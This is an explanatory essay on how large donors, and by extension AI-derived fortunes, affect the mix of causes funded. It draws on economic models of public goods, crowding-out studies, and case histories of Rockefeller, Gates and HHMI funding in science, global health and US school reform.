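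When wealth becomes concentrated enough, the condition that everybody keeps giving no longer holds. If $60,000 moves instead of $20,000, one neighbor has $30,000 and the other has $150,000. The poorer one gives nothing and the richer one pays for the whole park, which now gets $75,000. If one neighbor held all $180,000, the park would get $90,000. Past a certain point, then, concentration increases funding for the public good. Faias and colleagues describe a result by James Andreoni in which only the richest person gives once the number of potential givers is large. They also describe cases in which taking a dollar from each non-giver and handing it to the one giver leaves everybody better off, because the extra public good is worth more than a dollar to each non-giver. But concentration doesn't always benefit everybody. The poorer neighbor in this example is worse off, with a bigger park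 but half as much to live on.

The same logic predicts crowding out, in which other people or governments spend less on a cause because a new funder has arrived. If a government taxes the two neighbors $6,000 each and spends the $12,000 on the park, they cut their gifts by $12,000 in total. If a newcomer to the street gives $12,000 of her own, the neighbors cut their gifts by $8,000 and the park gains $4,000. An AI fortune is more like the newcomer's gift than the tax, so even in theory it should displace other funding only partly.

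### Who sets the mix

Studying which causes get funded requires a model with at least two public goods. *Models with Two or More Public Goods* (Cornes and Itaya, 2004) gives an example with two donors and two causes. One donor cares twice as much about the first cause as the second, and the other has the opposite preference. The table scales this example to $900 million of combined wealth and calls the causes science and the arts.

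| Science donor's wealth | Arts donor's wealth | Science gets | The arts get |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $850 million | $213 million | $425 million |
| $100–300 million | $800–600 million | $200 million | $400 million |
| $450 million | $450 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| $600–800 million | $300–100 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| $850 million | $50 million | $425 million | $213 million |

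The science donor would split her giving two to one in favor of science if she were the only donor. When she owns between one-third and two-thirds of the wealth, each donor funds only her favorite cause, and the mix shifts steadily with their fortunes. Once she owns two-thirds, total giving matches the split she would choose alone, even if the other donor still gives.

Beyond that point, part of any extra money the smaller donor gives to the arts would in effect go to the larger donor's other priorities. Say the science donor has $700 million and the arts donor $200 million. They each give $100 million to the arts, and the science donor also gives $400 million to science. If the arts donor received another $10 million and gave it all to the arts, the science donor would cut her own arts gift by $7.5 million. She would give $5 million of that to science and keep $2.5 million for private spending,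 so the arts would gain only $2.5 million.

Cornes and Itaya showed that voluntary giving can produce the wrong mix of public goods as well as too little money for them. When the science donor has $600 million, she is already at her ideal split, so moving a little money from science to the arts would leave her almost as well off. The arts donor would gain enough to compensate her and still come out ahead, but neither will make the change alone. Apart from the cases where one person owns everything, an equal division of wealth is the only one in their example that leaves no such bargain to make. The example has only two people with simple preferences, but Cornes and Itaya argue that the problem is general.

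Neutrality can also hold among donors with different causes if a chain of shared causes links them. Suppose one person gives only to a museum, a second gives to the museum and a laboratory, and a third gives only to the laboratory. If some wealth moves from the museum donor to the laboratory donor, the second donor can shift the same amount of her giving from the laboratory to the museum, leaving both institutions with the same funding as before. Donors with broad interests can therefore offset changes in other people's giving, as long as they notice the changes and already give enough to the causes they would need to cut back on.

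### Measuring crowding out and crowding in

Most of the evidence is about governments, which makes it harder to apply to private fortunes. The effect of public money on private giving is also hard to measure. After an earthquake, governments and private donors both give more to the Red Cross, so a simple comparison would make public money appear to attract private donations even if it reduces them.

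Andreoni reviewed his own and others' attempts to get around this in *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, a summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. An early study by Abigail Payne found that private gifts to a charity fell by about half the amount of its government grants. Andreoni and Payne later studied more than 8,000 US charities and found that gifts fell by about 75 percent of the grant amount. Among more than 13,000 Canadian charities, the figure was close to 100 percent.

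Donations fell mostly because charities cut their fundraising, not because donors reacted to the grants. For every $1,000 of government grants, direct contributions to the American charities rose by about $41, according to NBER's *Government Grants Crowd Out Fund-Raising by Charities* (2011). But the charities also cut their fundraising by $141, which lost them about $757 in donations because each fundraising dollar had been bringing in more than $5. Counting the $141 they saved, they were roughly $425 better off per $1,000 of grants. In Canada, people who gave directly gave more after a grant, and the whole decline came from galas and other fundraising events. In the neutrality theorem, donors cut back because they know the cause has enough money, like the neighbors in the park example, but many real donors stopped giving because nobody asked them.

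Andreoni, Payne and Smith (2014), in *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?*, found the opposite pattern in Britain. They followed 5,071 applications to a National Lottery program for charity projects needing £60,000 or more. Assessors scored each proposal on criteria such as its budget and the need it met, and a committee then approved about 61 percent. They compared the incomes of successful and unsuccessful applicants before and after the decision, then narrowed the comparison to applications that had only just succeeded or failed, because they argued that the outcome was close to random among near-identical proposals.

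The grants did not displace the charities' other income. For charities with incomes between £100,000 and £1 million a year, there were signs that a £1 grant raised total income by more than £1, an effect called crowding in. The benefit lasted well beyond the year of the award. The benefit was weakest for the biggest charities, but the typical grant was under 1 percent of their income, so any effect on them would be hard to detect.

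The American and British results probably differ largely because the money was for different things. Most of the lottery grants paid for new activities at fairly small organizations. A charity that has just opened a volunteer center has something new to raise money for, while one whose existing budget is suddenly full has less reason to ask for donations.

Estimates of crowding out also depend on how it is studied. *Government support and charitable donations* (2017), an analysis of many earlier studies, found that about two-thirds of estimates pointed to crowding out and one-third to crowding in. An extra dollar of government support was associated with a 64-cent fall in private giving in experiments, but a 6-cent rise in data from outside experiments. Experiments may exaggerate the reaction because they make it obvious to participants that somebody else has already paid. Real-world data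 can hide crowding out because events such as earthquakes raise both government support and donations. IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* concluded that there is little evidence of crowding out, which is a fair summary of the average in the real-world data but omits the large effects on fundraising in North America.

A big private donor could crowd out other giving more or less than a government does. Her money doesn't come out of other donors' taxes, which should weaken crowding out. But other professional funders may react more to her gifts than the public does. Andreoni and colleagues cite some evidence that foundations give less to charities that have won government grants, perhaps because foundations already know which charities are good and learn nothing from the award.

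If the 75 percent figure applied to a $1 billion gift for malaria charities, malaria work would gain only about $250 million, and other donors would have $750 million left to spend. If they gave it to other causes, the gift would indirectly have funded a broader mix. But much of the money might never reach charity if those donors had given to malaria only because a fundraiser called them. The studies above followed the charities that received the grants, so they don't show where the displaced donors' money went.

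Crowding in has its own drawback for pluralism. Small donors follow a large grant partly because they take it as a sign of quality. They add money and names to the cause but rely on the first funder's judgment, so their arrival raises ρ in the model.

### How one unusual donor can widen the mix

The first model is built around averages, which can be a poor guide for causes that need a lot of money at once. Suppose a research station costs $100 million, and 20,000 people would each gladly give $5,000 if they were sure the rest would too. Half a station is useless, so each has good reason to wait for the others to give. Andreoni calls this the zero-equilibrium, and it exists whenever a project has a large fixed cost that no single donor can cover. One donor with $100 million can build the station alone. A group of large early donors can also reassure everyone else, and fundraisers commonly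 line up about 30 percent of a building campaign's goal from a handful of people before announcing it. A field experiment in a university's capital campaign supported Andreoni's theory that seed money brings in other gifts.

Concentration makes funding for neglected causes depend more on chance. Suppose one donor in fifty cares about a rare disease. With five equal donors whose tastes are independent, there is a 90 percent chance that none of them cares and the disease gets no funding. If one does, it could get up to a fifth of all the money. With 2,600 equal donors, about 52 will care, and the disease would reliably get roughly 2 percent. Many independent donors are clearly better for patients if 2 percent is enough to do useful work. If it isn't, patients might prefer a small chance of a much larger share.

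But small donors may not choose causes independently. Andreoni argues that people rarely give unless asked, and an experiment he helped run supports this. When Salvation Army bell ringers at both main entrances of a suburban grocery store asked shoppers to please give, donations were nearly double what they were when the ringers stayed silent. If small gifts depend on requests, they will tend to go to causes that can afford to ask often or are easy to explain at a shop door. A thousand small donors could easily support a narrower range of causes than their number suggests.

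Suppose those thousand deciders have equal budgets and each gives 50 percent to religion, 30 percent to schools and 20 percent to hospitals. The effective number of deciders is 1,000, and the same formula applied to the causes gives an effective number of 2.6. If a new donor then funds only work on soil fungi, and her money makes up a quarter of the new total, the effective number of causes rises to 3.6 while the effective number of deciders falls to 16.

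The money is most evenly spread across causes when she supplies a little over a quarter of it. Once she supplies more than about 55 percent, it is less evenly spread than before she arrived, because soil fungi now dominate as religion used to. This assumes that the thousand other donors keep giving as before. If some of them stop as she gives more, she passes that share with a smaller donation.

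## How large donors have shaped science

In the models above, every dollar given to soil fungi paid for research on soil fungi. A real donor first has to find scientists to do the research, and most scientists already have a subject.

Donors have four main ways to get the research they want. They can offer grants for a topic and wait for applications. They can build an institute, which ties salaries, equipment and a director to one subject for decades. They can pay for fellowships, which change who will be working in a field in twenty years, even if someone else is funding it by then. And they can pay for measurements, such as counts of deaths from each disease, which other funders use to decide where to spend.

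### Rockefeller money and molecular biology

By 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation, endowed by the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, had supported physics and chemistry for more than a decade through university grants and fellowships. That year the mathematician Warren Weaver joined to run its natural sciences division. He taught himself enough science to talk to researchers and decided that the foundation should back one idea, that the tools of physics and chemistry could answer questions about living things. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, which keeps the foundation's records, he and his staff looked for researchers whose work crossed disciplines and persuaded them to take up biological problems.

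The program ran from 1933 to 1951 and made major grants to the California Institute of Technology and the universities of Copenhagen and Uppsala. It paid for Linus Pauling's work on chemical bonds and George Beadle and Edward Tatum's work on how genes govern metabolism. In 1938 Weaver coined the name "molecular biology" for the new field. Because money was tight in the Depression, he relied on small, targeted grants rather than endowing whole institutions.

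Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology*, an account from an association of donors, credits the foundation with rooting the field "almost singlehandedly". That claim is hard to check, because Pauling and the others would still have done research without Weaver's grants, and nobody can know what it would have led to. Both accounts also come from organizations that have reasons to think well of the foundation. Still, the program probably made science more varied, because it began well before government and industry paid for this work on any significant scale. One official with an unusual idea could add a subject that a committee of established biologists might have passed over.

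By the 1950s government and industry were funding molecular biology on a larger scale, so Weaver planned the foundation's exit and its move into agriculture. The foundation returned to laboratory research in 1984 with a program on rice, which plant biologists understood much less well than other staple crops. It had to persuade some of the best-qualified laboratories to take part. Researchers had a DNA map of rice by 1988 and had put new genes into the plant by 1990. About 700 scientists from some 30 countries had taken part by the time the program ended in 2000. A donor who enters a field early and leaves when other funders arrive has a lot of influence over how the field begins but much less over what happens later.

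### Federal money after 1945

Before the Second World War, the US government mostly paid for science of immediate use, such as coastal and geological surveys. *Evaluating the Role of Science Philanthropy in American Research Universities* (Murray 2013) describes how private patrons supported more fundamental work, often in astronomy. When several comets appeared over Boston in 1843, Harvard's supporters used the excitement to raise money for a telescope. Forty years later, the director of Harvard's observatory wanted an endowment to pay for steady research, but most donors preferred to build more and bigger observatories.

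Scientists disliked depending on donors' tastes. In 1945 L. C. Dunn, a zoologist at Columbia University, wrote that American support for science had "not been the result of decision but of chance". The same year Vannevar Bush's report to the president, *Science, the Endless Frontier*, argued that the federal government should pay for fundamental research. Bush was president of the Carnegie Institution of Washington, which steel money had endowed, yet his report gave philanthropy only a small part. The National Academies' *The Endless Frontier* (2020) attributes this partly to his experience in the war, which had convinced him that only the government could pay on the necessary scale.

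Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, and the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, grew quickly. By 2022 the federal government was spending $97 billion a year on basic and applied research, according to *Science Philanthropy's Implications for American Leadership in Innovation* (Conn, Cowhey and colleagues, 2025). The Gates Foundation, one of the largest private foundations, gave $8.47 billion to all its causes in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. That is less than a tenth as much, and only part of it paid for research.

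Federal money diluted the foundations' influence, but it also concentrated control over research funding. Several agencies spend the money, so a physicist turned down by one can apply to another, but a single Congress sets all their budgets and a president can change the rules for all of them. In 2001 the Bush administration sharply limited federal support for research on human embryonic stem cells. The limits didn't apply to private money, so Harvard scientists turned to rich donors. A $5 million challenge grant helped them raise about $40 million in under two years, which they used to launch a stem cell institute. Having many independent funders can protect against such restrictions by giving patients and scientists who disagree with a policy somewhere else to go.

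### How much donors pay for, and in which fields

Murray estimated that philanthropy provides almost 30 percent of research funding at the 50 American universities that spend the most on research. In 2009 these universities spent about $25 billion on research, of which $15 billion was federal. Foundations and other nonprofits gave $2.4 billion, or about 10 percent. The rest of her 30 percent is $4.3 billion of the universities' own money, which she counts as philanthropy because much of it comes from gifts and endowment income. But that $4.3 billion includes overhead costs that universities absorb, some of which they may cover from other sources. Philanthropy's true share is therefore between a tenth and a little over a quarter.

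She then compared the fields that receive federal money with those that receive individual gifts of more than $10 million.

| Field | Share of federal money, 2008 | Share of large gifts, 2005–11 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 35% | 57% |
| Life sciences | 26% | 15% |
| Engineering and architecture | 15% | 12% |
| Physical sciences, mathematics and computing | 14% | 4% |
| Energy and environment | 6% | 4% |
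| Social science | 5% | 8% |

The effective-number formula, applied to fields instead of donors, gives 4.3 for the federal money and 2.7 for the gifts, so the large donors as a group spread their money less evenly across fields than the government does. Adding the gifts to the federal money would lower its figure only to about 4.2, because the gifts came to about $1.2 billion a year and the federal money to $31 billion. Murray concluded that most modern patrons add to fields that are already well funded, whereas patrons a century earlier often filled gaps. Her data leave out independent medical centers and most foundation grants, though seven of the ten foundations that gave the most to these universities also favored practical research, mainly medical.

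Comparing whole fields can miss variety within them. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his former colleague Nathan Myhrvold gave more than $30 million for a telescope array to search for signals from extraterrestrial civilizations, a project that had always struggled to get steady government support. In the table this would count as physical science. Donors who pick a crowded topic can also add some variety in how people work on it. In 2007, industrialist David Koch gave $100 million for cancer research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where the cancer researchers already had ample federal funding. His gift changed how the work was organized, because the new institute put biologists and engineers in one building.

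### What it takes to change a scientist's direction

A study of grant rules provides the strongest evidence that private money can make science more adventurous. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a charity built on the aviation tycoon's fortune, gives biologists long-term, flexible support. National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants have short review cycles and deliverables fixed in advance, and they are hard to renew after a project fails.

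Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, compared scientists funded by HHMI with scientists funded by NIH. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Make better science less limits longer time* (2009), a blog account of the working paper, they tracked 73 life scientists whom HHMI had appointed between 1993 and 1995 through 2006. HHMI picks people who are already doing well, so a comparison with average NIH grantees would have proved little. The economists instead used NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, such as the Pew and Searle scholarships, according to Slate's report on the study. They weighted this group so that its records resembled those of the HHMI scientists, then compared how each group's output changed over time.

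The HHMI scientists published high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group, and their topics changed in ways that suggested they were exploring new lines of inquiry. Some of the gap may reflect selection, because HHMI's judges could have seen promise that a publication record doesn't show. HHMI's support is also generous, so the study can't fully separate the effect of freedom from that of money. Even so, it suggests that a private funder can widen the range of research by funding scientists differently, without choosing their topics. Murray thinks this may be philanthropy's most useful role, since federal agencies can copy the methods that work.

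Longer grants may not encourage everyone to take risks. In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked a nationally representative sample of academic researchers how hypothetical grants with randomly varied features would change their plans. Longer grants made only tenured researchers more willing to take risks. Longer and larger grants both reduced the focus on speed. The grants were hypothetical, but the pattern makes sense, since an untenured researcher whose risky project fails may not have a job when the grant ends.

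Paying scientists to work on a topic the funder has chosen is much more expensive. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied how scientists responded when NIH announced money for particular subjects, and found that even a small change of direction takes a substantial amount of funding. According to the abstract of an earlier draft, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which Myers called "a qualitatively small difference", took four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year. At that price, all of the OpenAI Foundation's current $1.5 billion a year of grant commitments would move about 1,500 scientists by one standard deviation.

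*How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?*, a summary from the American Council on Science and Health, an advocacy group, gives a lower premium of about 65 percent over what a scientist might have received without changing research direction. That figure may describe a smaller change in direction. The summary also says that the targeted grants raised publications by 16 to 24 percent, but that many scientists returned to their old interests when the money ended. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* reports that scientists were much more responsive to calls close to their existing work.

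These results suggest that a rich donor can narrow a large field only so far. Many cancer researchers won't switch topics, and those who do may later return to their old ones. This helps explain why Weaver looked for people whose work was already close to biology, and why donors who want lasting change build institutes and train students. A small field is easier to dominate. AI safety is one today, and malaria research was one in the late 1990s, when worldwide spending on it was about $84 million a year.

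### The Gates Foundation and malaria

After 2000, the Gates Foundation helped to roughly triple that sum, according to McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues (2009). *The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* covers all 1,094 global health grants that the foundation listed from 1998 to 2007, worth $8.95 billion. In 2007 the foundation spent $1.22 billion on global health, compared with the World Health Organization's annual budget of about $1.65 billion.

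The Gates Foundation's share of funding for research and development on neglected diseases has hardly changed since McCoy and colleagues cited an estimate of about a fifth. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025), which reports an annual survey of this spending, put the 2023 total at $4.17 billion, with $929 million from philanthropy. The foundation gave 83 percent of the philanthropic money, about $770 million, or 18 percent of the total.

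An earlier edition of the G-FINDER survey found that two donors supplied two-thirds of all funding for neglected disease R&D over ten years, according to Devex's *R&D for neglected diseases reliant on just two donors, G-FINDER report warns*. If the Gates Foundation gave a fifth and the other donor gave 47 percent, the effective number of deciders was below four, however many small funders there were.

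In a memo that became public in February 2008, Arata Kochi, who ran WHO's malaria program, wrote that leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'", with each one's funding linked to that of others in the group. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), Kochi feared that the Gates Foundation's dominance would weaken scientific peer review and could end WHO's role in making malaria policy. Peer review depends on scientists being willing to criticize one another's work, and they may hesitate if one project's failure could lead their shared funder to drop them all. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* reported that the foundation rejected the argument.

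Kochi was defending his own agency's position, and neither he nor anyone else measured whether reviewers became less critical. But the foundation clearly influenced which questions malaria scientists worked on. After Bill and Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria in 2007, the foundation emphasized a vaccine that would stop infected people from passing the parasite to mosquitoes, and a pill that would both cure malaria and block its spread. KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation's Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting* describes these changes. People who receive such a vaccine could still get malaria, so a scientist who aimed to reduce the number of sick children might have set different priorities.

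The Gates Foundation answers that it funds what others neglect. Its *Strategy Overview* (2011) describes its focus as problems that do great harm to poor people but "get too little attention and funding". The tripling of malaria research supports this, because the foundation added new money to a small field. In 2005 it gave the nonprofit PATH $107.6 million for trials of a malaria vaccine called RTS,S. In 2021 this became the first malaria vaccine that WHO recommended for wide use. The foundation also helped keep the field's funding steady in 2023, when government funding fell by $103 million and company funding by $52 million, but philanthropic funding, most of it from Gates, rose by $125 million.

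The return on all this is harder to estimate. Devex's *The new reality of R&D funding for neglected tropical diseases* reports a calculation by Policy Cures Research (now Impact Global Health) that each dollar of neglected-disease research produces $405 of benefits to society. But that figure includes products that don't exist yet and benefits through 2040.

The critics' best evidence concerns where the foundation's money goes and what it leaves out. McCoy and colleagues found that, excluding grants to international bodies, 82 percent of the money went to recipients in the United States and 5 percent to recipients in low- and middle-income countries. Only 12 of the 231 university grants went to universities in those poorer countries. This affects who gets trained and where future laboratories will be, though the international bodies pass much of their money on to poorer countries. McCoy and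 colleagues also thought the foundation's faith in vaccines drew attention away from clean water, housing and health systems. But they acknowledged that 42 percent of the money went to delivering care or supplying existing treatments, and that building health systems is a job for governments.

Gates Foundation grants to WHO are similarly skewed. BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* summarizes a 2025 study of 640 such grants, worth $5.5 billion, made between 2000 and 2024. Almost 60 percent of the money was for polio, and less than 1 percent was for non-communicable diseases, which include cancer and heart disease and cause 74 percent of deaths worldwide. The researchers placed much of the blame on WHO's member states. For four decades, these states have not raised their regular dues to match WHO's needs, which leaves it dependent on donors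 who specify how it must spend their money.

Dependence on a few funders is riskiest for the diseases that receive the least funding. Trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received no research funding in 2023. Devex's *The top grantees of the Gates Foundation in 2025* reports that the foundation plans to spend up to $200 billion and close by 2045. When the Rockefeller Foundation left molecular biology, government and industry were already moving in. In neglected diseases, by contrast, governments' share of funding had fallen to a record low of 63 percent by 2023, and total funding fell again in 2024, by nearly $97 million, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*.

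### Who counts the deaths

WHO estimated that malaria killed 655,000 people in 2010. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research body at the University of Washington that depends heavily on Gates Foundation funding, estimated 1.24 million. A donor who spent $1,000 for every death a disease caused would spend $655 million on malaria using WHO's estimate and $1.24 billion using IHME's.

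The Gates Foundation and the state of Washington funded the creation of the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in 2007. The foundation gave $105 million over ten years, and in 2017 it announced another ten-year grant, worth $279 million according to a commentary on BMJ's website. In August 2026 it committed $540.2 million for a further ten years, bringing the three grants to about $924 million. According to the University of Washington's *With landmark 10-year investment, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation* (2026), the new money will expand IHME's Global Burden of Disease study, which estimates the causes of illness and death, from about 925 locations to nearly 5,000. IHME makes its findings freely available, so they are a public good in the strict sense. Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, called them part of a "shared evidence base" for governments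 and funders.

*History of global burden of disease assessment at the World Health Organization* (Mathers, 2020) gives the fullest account of the dispute between WHO and IHME over their estimates. Colin Mathers managed WHO's estimates from 2002 to 2018, so he was a party to the dispute. WHO staff joined IHME's first big study as core collaborators but withdrew because they couldn't get full access to the data and methods. Experts at a WHO meeting traced IHME's high malaria figure to the way it interpreted verbal autopsies, which are interviews with relatives about how someone died. IHME also estimated fewer than 200,000 cases of tuberculosis in children in 2013, although health services had notified WHO of about 350,000 the year before.

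The foundation also worried about these differences and called a meeting on why WHO put child pneumonia deaths at 1.4 million and IHME put them at 0.85 million. Participants recommended running both groups' methods on the same data, but this never happened because IHME would not share its datasets or software. The foundation was IHME's main funder, so its failure to get the comparison suggests that IHME had some independence from it. Without the comparison, outsiders could not tell which estimate was better.

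WHO also has conflicts of interest. Christopher Murray, who leads IHME and earlier worked at WHO, argued that WHO's departments produce the statistics by which others judge them. Mathers conceded that some departments had interpreted data to show progress or attract funding, and that member states had pressed for changes, though he says WHO's leaders resisted in all but one case. A second set of estimates from a body that governments don't control helps protect against both problems. WHO adopted one of IHME's modeling methods for its own estimates of homicides. In 2016 WHO, IHME and others agreed on reporting standards, which led IHME to publish more of its data and code.

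The two organizations agreed in 2018 to work toward a single study. This would be less confusing for health ministries, but it would also remove the rival estimate that exposed errors on both sides. Few outsiders could produce another, because most academics and health ministries lack the computers and staff to reproduce IHME's calculations. Some may also be reluctant to try, as The Nation reported that some experts avoid criticizing IHME for fear of upsetting the Gates Foundation. More than 20,000 academic papers acknowledge the foundation's support.

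The figure for the Gates Foundation's share of neglected-disease research comes from an Impact Global Health survey that the foundation funds. Impact Global Health also receives core support from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but the best record of how much large donors matter is partly funded by two of them.

### Technology donors and the federal budget

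Several technology donors have also built their own institutes. Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan launched the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub in 2016 with $600 million over ten years, to study disease with scientists from Stanford and two campuses of the University of California. The Arc Institute, which works with the same three universities, opened in 2021 with $650 million from technology donors and gives its lead scientists eight years of flexible funding, much as HHMI does. Schmidt Sciences, founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, mostly funds researchers at other institutions.

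The institutes add new employers and new ways of paying scientists, but Biohub and Arc both work in biomedicine with universities that already attract a lot of money. Murray found the same pattern in the older gifts. The institutes' budgets are also small next to the government's. Biohub's original $60 million a year was about one eight-hundredth of NIH's $48 billion.

The balance could change if federal spending fell. For the 2026 fiscal year, the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH budget to $27.5 billion and the NSF's by more than half, according to Sweaty Spice's blog essay *The Defense Held and the Building Emptied Anyway*. Congress mostly refused. GHTC's *2025 Impact Report*, from a coalition that lobbies for global health research, also says interim House and Senate bills largely rejected the cuts.

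The NIH cut alone would have been $20.5 billion a year. Replacing that medical research funding would have taken more than half of the $37 billion a year that Nan Ransohoff estimated for all AI donors combined.

Cuts on that scale would also make private donors more important, even if they gave no more. If federal funding for Murray's 50 universities had fallen by 40 percent and nothing else had changed, foundations' share of research spending would have risen from about 10 to 13 percent. On her broader definition, philanthropy's share would have risen from 27 to 35 percent.

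Scientists have reacted even though most of the money survived. The blog essay cites a *Nature* poll in which three-quarters of the US-based scientists surveyed were considering leaving the country, and a sharp rise in their applications for European grants. Many who consider leaving may stay, but a donor building a new laboratory in the United States has to recruit from the same group.

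## How large donors have shaped public policy

Donors need governments to reform public schools on a large scale, because US public schools spend more than $800 billion a year, far more than any foundation could supply. Once a donor's idea becomes district policy, a child in a public school has less choice than a scientist who dislikes a donor's priorities, since the scientist can usually carry on with her old subject.

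### From a grant to a rule

A donor who thinks school districts should pay their best teachers more can pay a few districts to try it and hire economists to measure the results. She can fund the think tanks, unions and parents' groups that will argue for the idea to governors. She can also pay the salary of an expert who spends a year in a senator's office, and help elect people who agree with her.

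Charitable money can pay for everything on that list except elections, because no charity may support a candidate. In 1969, after an earlier wave of foundation activism, Congress passed a penalty tax on lobbying that deters private foundations from backing a particular bill. A donor who wants to influence elections must give without a tax deduction. She can give up to $3,500 per election directly to a candidate for Congress, or unlimited sums to a political nonprofit or a super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that can spend as much as it likes on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, but one of them can be a political nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret.

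### Small schools

In 2000 the Gates Foundation began paying for small high schools, some new and some created by dividing large ones. By early 2009 it had granted more than $2 billion to improve high schools, Bill Gates wrote in his annual letter that year. He had hoped that a few years of extra money would let schools reorganize and then do better at their old cost per student.

The statistician Howard Wainer argued that part of the case for small schools rested on a mistake. Reformers had noticed that many of the best-scoring schools were small, but small schools' averages depend more on luck. Even if all students were equally able, the average in a school that tests 100 of them would typically be four times as far from the true figure as the average in a school that tests 1,600. Small schools should therefore be common among both the best and the worst scorers. Wainer found this pattern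 among 1,662 Pennsylvania schools, where the 50 smallest included six of the 50 best scorers and nine of the 50 worst. A random group of 50 would typically have included one or two of each.

In his 2009 letter, Bill Gates conceded that many of the small schools his foundation had funded had not raised achievement significantly. He thought most of the failures were schools that had avoided deeper changes, such as letting principals pick their teachers. The foundation moved on to academic standards and teacher quality.

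Better evidence, which came later, was more favorable to small high schools. New York City had opened more than 100 of them with the foundation's help, and many had more applicants than places. In a study funded by the foundation, the research organization MDRC compared students who won a place by lottery with students who lost. Winners were about 9 percentage points more likely to graduate on time. By then the foundation had changed its strategy, and districts elsewhere had to decide whether to keep schools they had reorganized to suit its grants.

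### The Common Core

American states set their own standards for what children should learn, and a student who passed in one state could fail in another. In 2008 two advocates of shared standards, Gene Wilhoit and David Coleman, went to Seattle to ask Bill Gates for help, Lyndsey Layton reported in *The Washington Post* in 2014. The Gates Foundation then spent more than $200 million on what became the Common Core, a set of standards in mathematics and English. It funded the associations of state officials that organized the drafting, as well as groups whose support the standards would need, including both national teachers' unions and the US Chamber of Commerce.

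The federal government added a bigger incentive through Race to the Top, a competition for $4.35 billion in school grants that awarded 40 of its 500 points for developing and adopting common standards. The Gates Foundation offered states up to $250,000 each for help with their applications, and some of the education secretary's senior aides had come from the foundation. Forty-five states and the District of Columbia adopted the standards, most within about a year of the final draft in 2010. In 2013, almost two-thirds of Americans said in the PDK/Gallup poll that they had never heard of the standards.

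A legislator who asked a union, a business lobby and a think tank for independent opinions on the Common Core could have received three endorsements from groups funded by the Gates Foundation, and couldn't have told how much of their support the grants had produced. The groups may well have agreed with the standards anyway. Bill Gates told Lyndsey Layton of The Washington Post that the grants paid for expertise and weren't political, and the American Federation of Teachers later stopped taking the foundation's money for one of its programs.

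### Rating teachers

The foundation also designed a program called Intensive Partnerships for Effective Teaching, which ran from 2009 to 2016 in three school districts and four charter school networks. Each site scored its teachers on their students' test gains and on classroom observations. It then used the scores to guide hiring, dismissal, training, bonuses and promotion.

The program cost $575 million, of which the foundation paid $212 million, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's One of the Biggest Failures Yet in K-12 Philanthropy*. For every dollar from the foundation, the schools' own budgets and other funders contributed about $1.70. The evaluations also took up staff time worth about $73 million in 2014–15 alone, according to Education Next's *The Gates Effective Teaching Initiative Fails to Improve Student Outcomes*.

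The Gates Foundation paid two research organizations, RAND and AIR, to evaluate its effective-teaching program. RAND's *Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (2018), by Brian Stecher, Deborah Holtzman and colleagues, compared students at the seven participating sites with students in similar schools outside the program. The program was meant to improve student outcomes dramatically, but it did not. THE Journal's *Gates 'Effective Teaching' Initiative Delivers Few Benefits in Face of Failures* (2018) reports that newly hired teachers were no more effective than before, low-income and minority students had no better access to good teachers, and graduation rates did not rise. Teachers did find some of the training useful. Education Next was more critical, describing the results across many outcomes as "null to negative".

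RAND suggested that the sites had "succeeded more at measuring teaching effectiveness than at using the information", as quoted in Valdosta State University's *Gates’ Teacher Effectiveness Initiative Fell Short, Study Finds*. Teachers resisted the use of scores in tenure and dismissal decisions. RAND also thought large gains might depend on things outside a teacher's control, such as early childhood education and family support.

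By the time RAND reported, rating teachers partly on test gains had already spread far beyond the seven pilot sites. Race to the Top rewarded states for using such ratings, and the Obama administration later made them a condition for exempting states from parts of federal school law. Joshua Bleiberg and colleagues studied 44 states and the District of Columbia, which had introduced new rating systems at different times. They found no average effect on test scores, high school graduation or college enrollment, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out all but tiny gains. The foundation didn't cause all of this, since the federal government had its own reasons to want teacher ratings. But a pilot does little to protect the public from a bad policy if governments adopt it nationally several years before the results come in.

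### What voters and officials could undo

Voters and officials reversed much of this once they noticed it. In 2014 Indiana, Oklahoma and South Carolina repealed the Common Core. In 2015 Congress barred the federal education department from pressing states to adopt any particular standards, and ended federal pressure to rate teachers by test scores. The foundation also funded inBloom, a $100 million project to store student records, which shut down in 2014 after parents objected over privacy. Hillsborough County in Florida, one of the three districts in the teacher program, decided in 2015 to drop its rating system after costs exceeded its budget, the *Tampa Bay Times* reported.

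Other effects were harder to undo. Several states that rejected the Common Core kept much of its content under another name, partly because publishers had already rewritten textbooks and teachers had prepared lessons to match. Districts couldn't recover the money they had spent alongside the foundation's, and students couldn't redo the years they had spent in the program. Voters could remove the officials who had accepted the grants, but the foundation remained free to choose its next program.

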